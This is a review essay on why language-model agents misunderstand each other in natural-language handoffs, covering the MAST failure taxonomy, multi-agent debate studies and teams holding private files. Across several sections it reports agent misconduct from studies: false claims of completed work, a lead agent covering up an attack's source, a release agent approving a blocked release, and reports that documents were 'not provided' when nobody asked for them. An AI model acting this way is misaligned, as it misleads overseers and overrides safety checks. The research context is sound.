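# Misunderstanding between language-model agents that message each other in natural language

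## How language-model agents message each other, and where a message can fail

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that divide a job among themselves and coordinate by sending each other messages, usually in ordinary English. Each agent is a large language model (a neural network that learned to produce text by predicting the next word in large amounts of writing) with instructions, a working memory and often tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending an email. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company where the agent that processes new hires has to work with an IT agent to arrange computer access and with a finance agent to arrange pay.

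In a common layout, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the job into parts, delegates each part to a specialist agent and assembles what the specialists report back. Reid and colleagues describe this network as a hub with spokes, and note that the specialists generally do not see the full task. Other layouts have no central agent. Agents may work on a problem as equals, or each may have its own standing task and write to the others when their tasks overlap. In all of these layouts, unless the developers add a shared store of files, an agent has only its own instructions, its tool results and what other agents have told it.

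That link can carry very little information. In the developer kit that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a specialist, or "subagent", normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation. The orchestrator passes it only a prompt, so Anthropic advises developers to include any file path, error message or decision that the subagent will need. The subagent returns only its final message, which the orchestrator may summarise before a user sees it. Nous Research's documentation, *Subagent Delegation*, describes much the same design. However, Anthropic's kit can also "fork" a subagent that inherits the conversation so far, and it lets some subagents write to others by name.

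Developers keep the agents' contexts separate on purpose, because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window) and its answers can get worse as the window fills. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building multi-agent systems*, describes a customer-support agent that needs one fact from an order history more than 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. A separate lookup agent can read the history and return only 50 to 100 tokens. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues that a subagent's real value lies in what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. If so, leaving things out is the point of a handoff, the message that passes a task or its state from one agent to another. The Anthropic guide also warns that teams have built elaborate systems that lost context at each handoff and used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

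Agents can message each other in English without extra training because their models learned it in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Two developers who have never spoken can therefore connect their agents without first agreeing on a format. People can also read the messages. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this readability with the private codes that agents tend to develop when they learn a task together, which are compact but which human auditors cannot understand. The paper also calls natural language error-prone and liable to drift in meaning as developers update their models separately. Some theorists hold that natural language is the wrong medium for agents altogether.

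Writing a message in English does not guarantee that the receiver will understand it as the sender meant it. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) separates agent communication into a layer that delivers the message, a layer that organises its form and a layer at which the agents align on what it represents. Software can confirm that a message arrived in a valid format, but the receiver may still misunderstand the request. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, traces this gap between receiving and understanding a message to Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication. Shannon's theory measures how much doubt remains about which signal the sender transmitted, and it assumes that both ends use the same fixed rules to encode and decode. Without shared rules, two parties can receive an identical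 signal without errors and assign it different meanings.

### From the intended task to the action

Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, break a single handoff into a chain:

intended task → message → reconstructed task → action

The sender writes a message to convey a task. The receiver infers the task from the message and then acts. Yang and colleagues define the inferred task by behaviour, as the description the receiver picks when offered several similar ones. They score two errors separately. An interpretation failure occurs when the inferred task is not equivalent to the intended one, regardless of how either is worded. An execution failure occurs when the action scores below a pass mark. A receiver can make either error without the other, and their experiments support this distinction.

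Much can go wrong before the receiver interprets a message, so two links in the chain are too few to sort the failures that developers complain of. In an example from Schoenegger and colleagues, a policy agent tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". To extend the example, suppose that the cases are 500 bank transfers, and that the policy agent wants a flag on any transfer that raises even a mild concern, so that a person can look at it. If a doubtful transfer goes through without a flag, at least five different things could have happened.

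A message may fail because it omits a fact the receiver needs. The policy agent had read an email about an investigation into a supplier, but its message did not mention the supplier. No receiver, however able, could have recovered the missing information from the message. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agent teams in business settings, measured a loss of this kind. A manager's message contained a hedge (a word or phrase that marks uncertainty), and 137 of the 146 summaries at the first handoff dropped it. An agent that reads only such a summary cannot tell that the manager was unsure. Distortions of scope were much rarer, at between 0 and 3.3 per cent.

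The message may also have said too little. "Flag high-risk cases" names the right subject but gives no standard for high risk, and a careful newcomer to the job would ask for one. Reid and colleagues give a similar example, "set the counter", which doesn't specify the counter or the value. They warn that language-model agents may invent the missing details where a person would ask. In an account of its research system, which the programmer Simon Willison has highlighted, Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries; of these, the policy agent's instruction includes only an objective.

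Suppose instead that the policy agent stated its standard, but the execution agent ignored it. By the three-hundredth transfer, the instruction is far back in a crowded context, and the execution agent has begun to flag transfers by amount alone. Reid and colleagues list ignoring and forgetting among the ways agents fail each other. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes faults of expression, such as incomplete or ambiguous goals, from the reader's own lapses, as in this example, which include relying too heavily on the most recent text.

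A misreading occurs when the receiver takes the message to mean a different task or claim from the one the sender meant. In Schoenegger and colleagues' example, the policy agent uses "high-risk" for any concern, while the execution agent takes it to cover only severe ones. They argue that such a difference can arise even between agents built on the same model, because further training, different instructions or separate updates each shift how an agent uses a term. Reid and colleagues describe a power cut in which a grid-management agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and invites residents to resume normal use, and the surge in demand causes a worse blackout. Both examples are invented, so they show that the mechanism is coherent but not how often it occurs.

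Finally, the execution agent may have understood the message but done the work badly. For example, it may restate the broad standard correctly, then check 480 transfers and report that it checked 500. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) records similar behaviour. Some agents stated the privacy policy correctly and then violated it, and others reported messages sent or bookings completed when their tool-call logs contained no such step. Better wording from the sender would not obviously have prevented these failures. The paper recommends judging a run by what the agent sent or did.

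These categories can overlap, because thinness is a property of the message and misreading happens at the receiver. The three-word instruction to the execution agent would very likely show both. A useful test is whether the receiver could have noticed that something was missing. An agent that finds no threshold and makes one up could have noticed, but an agent whose own instructions already define "high-risk" as severe would see no gap and have no reason to ask. Telling agents to ask when in doubt therefore doesn't help in the second case.

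### Why a fluent reply proves little

All five failures have the same result, an unflagged transfer, so the outcome doesn't show which one occurred. The conversation may not help much either. Suppose the execution agent replies that it has reviewed the transfers and flagged the high-risk ones. This is true under its own reading of "high-risk". The policy agent has a broader standard in mind, but the reply uses its vocabulary and is the answer it expected. Schoenegger and colleagues call this a silent failure, in which both agents believe that they are enforcing the same policy. The mismatch would have been plain if the execution agent had said that it flagged "the 12 transfers in the top severity band".

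Yang and colleagues point out that checking the result does not always catch a misunderstanding, because a wrong interpretation sometimes passes the test. If Monday's queue contains severe cases and harmless ones but nothing in between, the broad and narrow standards produce identical flags, and the disagreement stays hidden until an intermediate case arrives.

Errors can grow over longer chains of agents. Abbaschian cites research which found that people in conversation stop to clear up some problem in it about once every 1.4 minutes, and worries that a chain of agents may have no point where this happens. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) put product reports through a line of agents that interpreted them, drafted advertising copy and polished it. Across five groups of runs, the final copy had drifted from the original report by 5.67 to 7.33 on a ten-point scale.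 The paper's hypothesis is that the copy drifted because later agents could not see the original. Some drift is also to be expected in this task, since advertising copy has to depart somewhat from a technical report.

### Common ground and saying enough

The policy agent and the execution agent lack what psychologists of language call common ground, which is what both parties know and know that they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people build it up moment by moment, and that each contribution to a conversation has two phases: one person presents an utterance, and the other gives evidence of having understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. They distinguish a listener who did not notice the utterance, one who noticed it, one who heard the words correctly and one who understood what the speaker meant. People look for positive evidence of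 understanding, such as a next remark that makes sense only if the listener followed, and do not treat the absence of complaint as enough. Shared pretraining does not replace this process. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, distinguishes information that two people both happen to hold from information that is part of their common ground. Two copies of one model have the same English and the same general knowledge, yet neither can assume that the other has seen this morning's email. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that earlier research found models' grounding behaviour shallow when their partner is a person, with most of the effort of alignment left to the human, and between two agents there may be nobody to make that effort.

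Listeners also rely on speakers to cooperate. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people treat talk as a cooperative effort and expect one another to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as the purpose requires but no more. He called this last expectation the maxim of Quantity. Because listeners count on it, they read meaning into what a speaker leaves out, and a speaker who breaks it without saying so is liable to mislead them. If a summary omits the manager's hedge, a reader who trusts it to be informative enough will conclude that the manager was sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that the maxims can also conflict, so that a speaker may have to choose between saying too little and saying something without enough evidence. A policy agent that has no exact threshold for "high-risk" faces that choice. Agents that learned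 from human writing may well draw the same inferences as people do from what a message omits, though this needs testing model by model.

### What would settle the matter

The question is whether natural language is a reliable protocol between agents, or whether its fluency hides differences in how they read the same words. Failures alone can't settle this, because they can have other causes. If most happen because a fact was never sent, or because an agent read the message correctly and then did the work badly, natural language is largely not to blame, and a different notation would have failed too. The case for natural language would be strong if different models, given the same complete message, reliably understood it as the same task, and if the remaining errors were found before anyone acted on them.

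The opposite case needs evidence of receivers that have every relevant fact in front of them, settle on different tasks, and give replies that do not reveal the difference. A high failure rate alone is not enough. Evidence from remedies can also be ambiguous. If a team does better once its agents exchange structured messages, with fixed, named fields in place of free text, the form may have removed an ambiguity, or it may only have made the sender fill in a threshold that it would otherwise have left out. A trial can tell these explanations apart only if both versions of the message carry the same information.

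## What recorded failures inside agent teams show

Most of the evidence on how agent teams fail comes from traces, which are full records of a run, with every message, tool call and output. Researchers can read them afterwards to work out what went wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used traces to develop the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which several later studies use as a starting point.

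### Building the taxonomy

Six experts read 150 traces of agent teams working on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. The teams ran on published frameworks, software kits for running several agents together. In two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, the agents play the staff of a software company. In AG2, an assistant may be paired with a "proxy" that only runs the assistant's code. In the AppWorld team, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as a phone or a music service.

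The experts identified 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the finished work. To test the definitions, annotators independently labelled some of the traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

That figure is high, but it comes from people who had developed the definitions together, and outsiders may find the labels harder to use. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three failures in teams of forecasting agents, and one of the three fitted no single mode. The paper placed it closest to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents converging on different interpretations of the same target, whereas MAST defines mode 2.4 as withholding information.

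A sample of 150 traces is small for estimating how common 14 different failures are, so Cemri and colleagues had a language model apply the definitions to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its agreement with human labels was 0.77. The percentages in the current version of MAST come from this larger set, so they depend on how one model interpreted conversations between other models. This is a particular weakness for studying misunderstanding, because a labelling model that takes "high-risk" in the same narrow sense as the agent that received the message will miss the error.

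### The modes that concern messages

Eight of the 14 failure modes concern what agents tell each other or how they act on it. The first six in the table make up the category of misalignment between agents, and the last two belong to the system design category.

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent meets unclear or incomplete information and carries on without asking | 6.8% |
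| Information withholding | An agent has information that could change another agent's decision and does not pass it on | 0.85% |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it, or barely considers it | 1.9% |
| Task derailment | The work drifts away from its objective | 7.4% |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
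| Disobeyed role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role, for example by behaving like another agent | 1.5% |
| Lost conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and falls back to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% |

In a trace from the AppWorld team, one agent withheld information that another needed. The supervisor asked the phone agent to log in to an account and gave it an email address as the username. The phone agent had read the app's documentation and could tell from it that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address without telling the supervisor. The login failed, and the supervisor did not ask what the app required. Further attempts failed in the same way, and the team did not complete the task.

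Both agents in this exchange seem to have understood "username" the same way, and one more sentence from the phone agent would probably have prevented the failure. Cemri and colleagues present the case as information withholding, though they note that the supervisor also failed to seek clarification. The phone agent also used an address that it had reason to think was wrong, which looks like a reasoning-action mismatch. One failure can therefore fit three failure modes, and the count for each mode depends on how many of them the labeller records.

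### Taking the headline figure apart

Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3 per cent of the labels in MAST, but the category is much broader than failures of communication. Its largest part, at 13.2 percentage points, is the mismatch between an agent's own reasoning and its action, which doesn't involve misunderstanding another agent. For example, an agent may write "I should check the date first" and then skip the check.

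The three modes that plainly concern messages are failure to ask, withheld information and ignored input. Together they make up about 9.6 per cent of labels. Disobeyed roles would add 1.5 points. Task derailment is harder to classify, because an agent can leave its task after misunderstanding a message or lose track of the task in a long conversation. Adding all derailments to the three message modes would bring the total to about 17 per cent, roughly half of the headline figure.

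These 14 percentages are shares of all labels, so they add up to 100. One run can carry several labels, so the percentages don't show what proportion of runs had a communication failure. They also don't show what proportion of failed runs would have succeeded with better communication. Cemri and colleagues found the same labels in some successful runs too, so a labelled fault did not necessarily make a run fail.

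MAST has no mode for misreading, which is a more serious difficulty for the question of natural language. If an agent misreads a complete instruction and does the wrong job, a labeller would probably record a disobeyed task specification (11.8 per cent of labels) or a task derailment. Neither label distinguishes whether the agent misunderstood, forgot or disregarded the instruction. The 9.6 per cent is therefore an estimate of some visible lapses in communication. The published shares would look the same whether misreadings were rare or fairly common within the other modes.

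Failure to ask is the most common of the three message modes, which fits other researchers' findings with human users. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 studies of agent failures, describes tests in which people's requests lacked details that a tool needed. Models tended to make up plausible values instead of asking. A labeller can catch this failure because the message visibly lacks a detail, but has little reason to apply the mode to a case like the "high-risk" one, where the receiver already had its own definition.

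### Why the published percentages differ

Published figures for MAST differ between versions. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, a workshop paper that preceded the main paper, used four annotators and listed 18 failure modes in four categories. An earlier version of the main paper, based on a little over 200 traces, put 41.77 per cent of failures under specification, 36.94 per cent under misalignment between agents and 21.30 per cent under verification. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quoted those shares more than a year later. The current version of the main paper, based on 1,642 traces, gives shares of about 44, 32 and 24 per cent and renames the first category system design.

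The sample grew between the two versions and its mix of frameworks, models and tasks changed, but agents did not become better at communicating. The mix affects each label's share of the total. A framework in which agents often get stuck in loops, for example, will add many labels for repeated steps, which lowers the share of every other label.

The models in the current set include GPT-4o and members of the Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which developers were using in 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them. Two of the most common modes in MAST, repeating finished steps (15.7 per cent) and not recognising when to stop (12.4 per cent), look like the faults of weak models. If newer agents make fewer of these errors, communication failures could be a larger share of the remaining failures even as they become rarer. The old percentages don't show whether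 this has happened.

### Better instructions, more checking and the limits of protocols

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether better design would help ChatDev. A version with improved role instructions raised the success rate on 32 programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and another that added more checking before the team could finish raised it by 15.6. If each task was run once, those gains equal three and five more tasks completed successfully. With so few tasks, chance could account for much of either gain, and the difference between the two is too small to rank them.

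The agents communicated in natural language in both versions, so the gains are some evidence that a team using English can do better when its developers specify more and check more. The gains don't rule out that English hurt performance, because no version had the agents exchange the same information in another form.

Cemri and colleagues think standard message formats would not be enough to fix these failures. Such protocols help agents from different suppliers connect, but the misalignment in MAST arose between agents that already shared a framework and could exchange messages freely. The phone agent could message its supervisor but didn't report the login rule. A form with a mandatory field for "login requirements" might have prompted it to do so, but only if a developer had foreseen that this fact would matter.

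Cemri and colleagues suggest that the agents lack theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. On this account, the phone agent failed to consider that the supervisor had not seen the documentation. The idea is close to common ground, since an agent cannot decide what to say without some estimate of what the receiver already knows. Albayaydh and colleagues emphasize the setting more. They note that research on software agents identified coordination and communication problems decades before language models existed, but that these problems now arise in a new way, through roles described in natural language and protocols that nobody has formally verified.

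### How many failures fit the theory-of-mind explanation

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, put the explanation to a small test. They took traces that carried a MAST misalignment label and tried to turn each one into a question about what another agent knew. A trace qualified only if it met four conditions:

- another agent had an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge;
- the acting agent failed to take it into account;
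- the trace contained enough evidence to identify a better action;
- the researchers could write a reasonably clear question and answer about it.

In one qualifying trace, from a software team, a coder scheduled a program by putting a time such as "09:30" in a field that accepts only a whole number of hours. The tester went straight to checking whether the program ran on schedule. Anyone answering the resulting item has to say which format the coder believed to be valid and what the tester should have checked first.

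Of the 242 traces that Ishfaq and Melo coded, 39 (about 16 per cent) produced a usable item. They had already excluded another 258 traces from AG2 because the "other agent" was a proxy that ran code and had no beliefs to track. They based this exclusion on a sample of eight AG2 traces, all of which had this problem. Including AG2, 39 of 500 traces produced an item. MAST's category of misalignment "between agents" therefore includes many runs in which an agent was in effect struggling with a tool.

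The yield also varied widely by source. MetaGPT teams running on GPT-4o supplied 28 items from 53 traces, while teams on CodeLlama supplied none from 86. In many of the CodeLlama traces, agents echoed their prompts or looped through questions and answers, so there was no recognisable misunderstanding to ask about. Ishfaq and Melo warn against reading this as a ranking of the models' social reasoning, because the tasks and types of failure also differed.

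In one ChatDev case, the programmer agent received conflicting instructions. The task called for a program controlled by typed commands, but the framework had inserted a setting that called for a graphical design. The agent built a graphical interface, so labeling the failure as an agent ignoring its instructions could misidentify the cause. Ishfaq and Melo coded all 13 ChatDev traces they examined as ambiguous, including this one.

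The 39 items show that some recorded failures can be described as failures to track a partner's knowledge. They don't show whether better theory of mind would have prevented those failures. Ishfaq and Melo tried to find out by training a small model on the items, but the training left the model practically unchanged. Under a scoring method that rewarded overlap in wording, it passed the same 2 of 28 test items before and after training. The experiment therefore gives no evidence either way.

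### Failed debates

In a debate, agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A fact is less likely to get lost than in a chain of handoffs, because every agent can see what the others have said. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 such tasks, typically with teams of three, five or seven agents. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge. In most tasks, the agents first answered independently, then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and continued for up to five rounds. The agents were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranging from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to an OpenAI model with 120 billion. All were much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026.

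The study focuses on the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. A language model summarised each one and labelled its errors, often several per debate. On a sample of 200, the model's labels matched human annotators' labels well, scoring 0.91 out of 1 for broad categories and 0.84 for finer ones.

Failures of recovery appeared in 94.9 per cent of the failed debates. Pitre and colleagues define these as cases in which an error, a disagreement or a chance of correction arises and the group fails to detect, repair or preserve the better-supported answer. The figure is less surprising than it looks, because a group that talks for several rounds and still ends up wrong has almost by definition failed to correct itself.

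Pitre and colleagues had a model label errors in 500 successful debates, and it found at least one in 91.2 per cent of them. Mistakes in reasoning and in the use of evidence were about as common in successful debates as in failed ones. The widest gap was in persistent wrong framing, their term for agents keeping to a flawed interpretation after someone has offered a correction or an alternative. This appeared in 60 per cent of failed debates and 8 per cent of successful ones.

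The 7.5-fold ratio probably overstates the effect. The labelling model was told to explain the failure in failed debates, but was not told the outcome of successful ones. This difference in instructions also affected communication errors, which appeared more common in successes (34.6 per cent) than in failures (18.4 per cent). Pitre and colleagues attribute this mostly to minor faults that were labelled only under the instructions for successful debates, and they therefore interpret only large gaps. The 7.5-fold gap is large, but a framing that persists to the end is also more likely to produce a wrong answer, so the label and the outcome are not independent.

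Only 456 of the 3,211 failed debates, or 14 per cent, have a label from the paper's category of communication failures. Of these, 29 involved poor sharing of information, and 98 involved agents that visibly interpreted the task or its terms differently. Those differences of interpretation appeared in only about 3 per cent of all failed debates, and they were among the errors that agents corrected more easily. Other categories also include misunderstandings. In 351 debates an agent misinterpreted the question, and in 55 the group treated answers that differed in meaning as the same.

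This is mild evidence in favour of natural language, at least where agents can see the same question and compare short answers. Comparing answers helps expose different readings of the question. If one agent takes it to be about revenue and another about profit, their numbers will usually disagree, and they have a reason to find out why in the next round. When an agent receives a handoff and reports "done", there is no second answer to compare. Debates are also weak evidence about tasks in which each agent holds only some of the needed facts.

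The more common failure in the debates was that a clear message had no effect. In 13.5 per cent of them, at least one agent began with the right answer, but the others overrode it and the group finished wrong. A correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in only 5.8 per cent. With seven agents, these figures were 17.7 and 2.5 per cent. Nothing suggests that the majority misunderstood the minority. Stated confidence was also a poor guide to correctness, since it rose by about 10 points in incorrect debates and by about 6 in correct ones.

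Changes to the team's structure did little to reduce failures. Explicit roles had no detectable effect. Improved role instructions did help in ChatDev, but the tasks there were very different. Giving agents access to relevant documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Many of these teams had been failing because they lacked evidence that better-worded messages could not have supplied.

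Comparing teams made up of copies of a single model with mixed teams would bear directly on whether different models read the same words differently. Pitre and colleagues report fewer communication failures in the single-model teams. However, the two kinds of team worked on different sets of questions, so the observation should carry little weight. Pitre and colleagues give the same reason in an appendix for not comparing them.

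### Tracing a failure to one agent and one step

If researchers could reliably find the message at which a run went wrong, they could examine what was wrong with it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the Who&When dataset to test how well automated methods find such errors. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each failed run and explained the reason in words. The dataset has 184 failed runs, all with GPT-4o as the underlying model, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Researchers usually define the decisive error as the earliest one that causes the failure, as in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026).

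According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than random guessing. An agent may speak many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent without finding the mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives results for one half of the dataset, where GPT-4o read whole traces and picked the right agent 59.8 per cent of the time but the right step only 6.9 per cent of the time, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step.

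Even a good score can mislead if the decisive errors in a dataset tend to fall at a similar point in the run, because a method can then do well by always guessing that point without reading the messages. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies position as the main confounding factor in this kind of test, so it reports how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

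Newer datasets are larger. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses 1,750 multi-agent runs from a successor called Who&When Pro, and leaves out the single-agent runs because existing methods already score close to the maximum on them. Interaction between agents apparently accounts for much of the remaining difficulty, though multi-agent runs may differ in other ways too. *BLADE* (2026) looks for the fault by auditing how agents use information, and tests the approach partly on runs in which researchers had deliberately inserted an error. The origin of the failure is then known and doesn't depend on an annotator's judgement, but an inserted error may not resemble the ones that agents make on their own. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers often don't have the correct answer to compare with, so they usually have less information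 than either kind of test provides.

Some researchers doubt that many failures have a single decisive step. Misunderstandings are especially open to this doubt because they involve two agents. In the phone-login trace, an annotator could blame the phone agent for not mentioning the username rule, or the supervisor for supplying an email address and never asking why the login failed. Either choice is defensible, but in a dataset that allows only one, the other counts as an error. Even careful labeling cannot test whether a particular message caused the failure. A more direct test is to change that message, run the team again from that point and see whether it now succeeds.

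A trace also records the intended task and the inferred one only as far as the agents spelled them out. A labeller has to reconstruct both from the text, and may make the same assumptions that misled the receiver. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by specifying the intended task themselves before any agent writes a message.

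## What happens when agents hold private files, and what developers report

The agents in Cemri and colleagues' traces shared a framework and worked for one owner. Agents acting for different people don't have this advantage. A buyer's agent cannot open the seller's files, and the two may want different deals. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs of teams whose members each held private information. They chose beforehand which documents each agent would have and what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wanted, so they could compare what an agent wrote with what it had been given.

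### Sealed containers and four messaging tools

Each agent ran in its own container, a sealed software environment with its own documents, tools and passwords. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, Codex with two versions of GPT-5.6, and Cursor with Grok 4.6, all recent commercial products much stronger than the models behind the MAST traces. They could reach each other only through four tools. One listed the other agents and their advertised abilities, one sent a message, and one waited for replies. The fourth, which only the lead agent could use, filed the finished work and ended the run.

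The 488 scenarios come from eight lines of work. In 224 of them, a lead agent has to draft a legal document, and specialist agents hold some of the papers it needs. The rest cover customer records, risk management, a growing data team, software engineering, security incidents, shopping and contract negotiation. In some scenarios all the principals want the same result, while in others they compete or one agent has private instructions to cover something up.

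Shekkizhar and colleagues scored the runs in three layers. They logged what happened inside each container, such as tool calls and changes to files. They checked whether the finished work was correct. They also read each agent's messages to grade how well the agent had served its own principal, so an agent that leaked a secret could score badly even if the team's document was perfect.

The researchers used the traces to build A2-Failures, a taxonomy of 20 failure modes. Five concern finding other agents and delegating to them, five concern keeping a consistent picture of the facts, four concern verification, and six concern conduct. Software did much of the tagging, and people verified the most important tags. The researchers matched models to products they work well with, so a fault in the model can look like a fault in the product. The paper therefore makes claims about which failures occur,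 not how often.

### Agents that never ask

In many runs the lead agent never wrote to anyone. One Codex lead had to prepare a memo on a fee letter, but its folder lacked several documents that the deal papers mentioned, including a commitment letter. The communications analyst, one of three agents in the directory, had the commitment letter. The lead contacted nobody, drafted the memo from the two documents it had and reported that the other documents "were not available for review".

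Codex leads sent no messages in 46 runs and never mentioned the other agents in any of them. Some Claude leads considered the other agents but decided not to message them. In a review of an employee handbook, the lead reasoned that neither colleague had requested the memo, so it had no reason to send them privileged work. That is sensible caution about sharing a document, but it doesn't explain why the lead didn't ask its colleagues for anything.

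The wording of the task largely determined whether a lead contacted other agents. Leads tended to write to them when the task named the documents those agents held, but not when it didn't mention that documents were missing, even though they could still consult the directory. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' transcripts, however, a Codex lead noticed that its assignment referred to eight attached documents while its folder contained four, and it asked the communications analyst for the rest. This is an exception to their statement elsewhere that agents contacted peers only when told to.

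A better message format would not help an agent that sends no message. But the pattern is some evidence of how these agents read instructions. A junior lawyer told to summarise eight documents but given only four would probably ask for the others, even if the instruction didn't say who had them.

A lead agent that hasn't asked the other agents for a document may mislead its reader by reporting that the document wasn't provided. In a zoning case, the lead wrote in its report that the excerpts from the local ordinance "were not furnished", and it took every zoning standard from another report's account of them. The only other agent had the excerpts. In a sales case, a coordinator left a decision pending because four departments "did not issue records", although it had sent none of its four messages to the marketing agent, which was one of the four. A client who reads "not provided" and relies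 on Grice's maxim of Quantity will assume that somebody looked for the document.

### Requests for files that the receiver cannot see

Leads that did write sometimes asked specialists to analyze material that only the leads had. One Claude lead briefed a technical specialist on a privileged memo from Brussels as background to its request. The specialist replied that it did not have the memo and that its whole answer came from the only document it had, an internal investigation report. In another run, a specialist told the lead that the missing contract was probably on the lead's own machine.

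These leads treated the contents of their own folders as shared knowledge. Some specialists corrected the error by listing the files they had, and one put this list above its answer and asked the lead to read it first. Others accepted the request's assumptions and didn't mention the missing files. In that case, the lead receives a fluent analysis based on its own summary and may count it as a second opinion.

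### Lost limits and early filings

Agents also dropped, narrowed or broadened limits when they delegated tasks. Shekkizhar and colleagues give price ceilings, renewal caps and approval gates (points at which somebody has to sign off) as examples. They print no transcript of this failure, but one from a related failure mode shows how a limit can disappear. A coordinator handling a request for a special discount asked the legal specialist whether an authoritative review existed. The specialist's full answer gave approval with conditions, price protection for at most 12 months and a renewal cap of 7 per cent. The coordinator never passed this on to the agent in charge of the customer database, and the final record lacked the supporting evidence, the limits and the decision.

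The coordinator had asked the right question and received a clear reply, but the limit was lost between that conversation and the next. Passing on an approval without its conditions is even more dangerous, because the next agent sees what looks like a complete instruction and has no reason to ask for more.

Lead agents also filed before their colleagues had answered. In a comparison of expert market-share figures, a Cursor lead wrote to a financial analyst and a technical specialist, which then began writing to each other and to a third colleague. The financial analyst replied to the lead, which drafted and filed its memo. The technical specialist, which held the expert report, had been waiting for the financial analyst, and the run had closed by the time it tried to send its assessment. Early filing became more common as teams grew. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, current systems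 give a lead no way to tell whether a colleague is still working or stuck.

That run scored 0.95 out of 1, and the zoning report with the "missing" ordinance scored 0.91. Scores for legal tasks depended on the content of the finished document, much of which a lead could write from its own files. Replacing the lead changed the scores considerably, while replacing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. A developer who looks only at the score would not learn that half the team had gone unheard.

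### Two records of one agreement

Some tasks require two agents to file separate records that match. In a negotiation over cloud services, the buyer's agent listed the terms it was about to file, including a 12-month contract, $7,900 of monthly usage and a 12 per cent discount. It asked the seller's agent to object to any difference before filing, and the records matched. Other pairs skipped this step and filed records that differed.

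A security case shows that fixed fields can mislead too. An analyst agent had evidence that an attack had come through one server, but the lead agent, which was covering up the true source, reported isolating a different one. The analyst objected, but the lead refused to change its target. In its final record, the analyst named the compromised server in the free text but entered the other one in the field for the contained host. Shekkizhar and colleagues treat this as a failure to act on a contradiction, but the entry is arguably accurate, since the lead had said it isolated that server. The field's name could refer to the host that had been isolated or the one that should be, and a format check would accept either.

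Replacing an agent-to-agent protocol with a direct relay made no systematic difference to outcomes. Clear messages did not always change what the recipient did. A security reviewer filed an unambiguous "block" on a software release, but the release agent, which had a private instruction to ship, filed an approval.

### No agent went back to the source

No agent in the traces fetched a source or queried a system again to test a colleague's factual claim. The paper's clearest example concerns the 2026 World Cup final, which took place after the models' training data ended. In one run, only a Cursor analyst had access to the web. After its built-in browsing tool rejected two requests, the analyst told the lead that it had no web access, without trying an ordinary shell command. The team scored zero. A Codex analyst in the same position tried the shell command and reported that Spain had won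 1–0.

The claim of "no web access" was false but clearly worded, and everyone on the Cursor analyst's team presumably understood it in the same way. A second attempt to access the web would have helped, but better shared definitions would not have.

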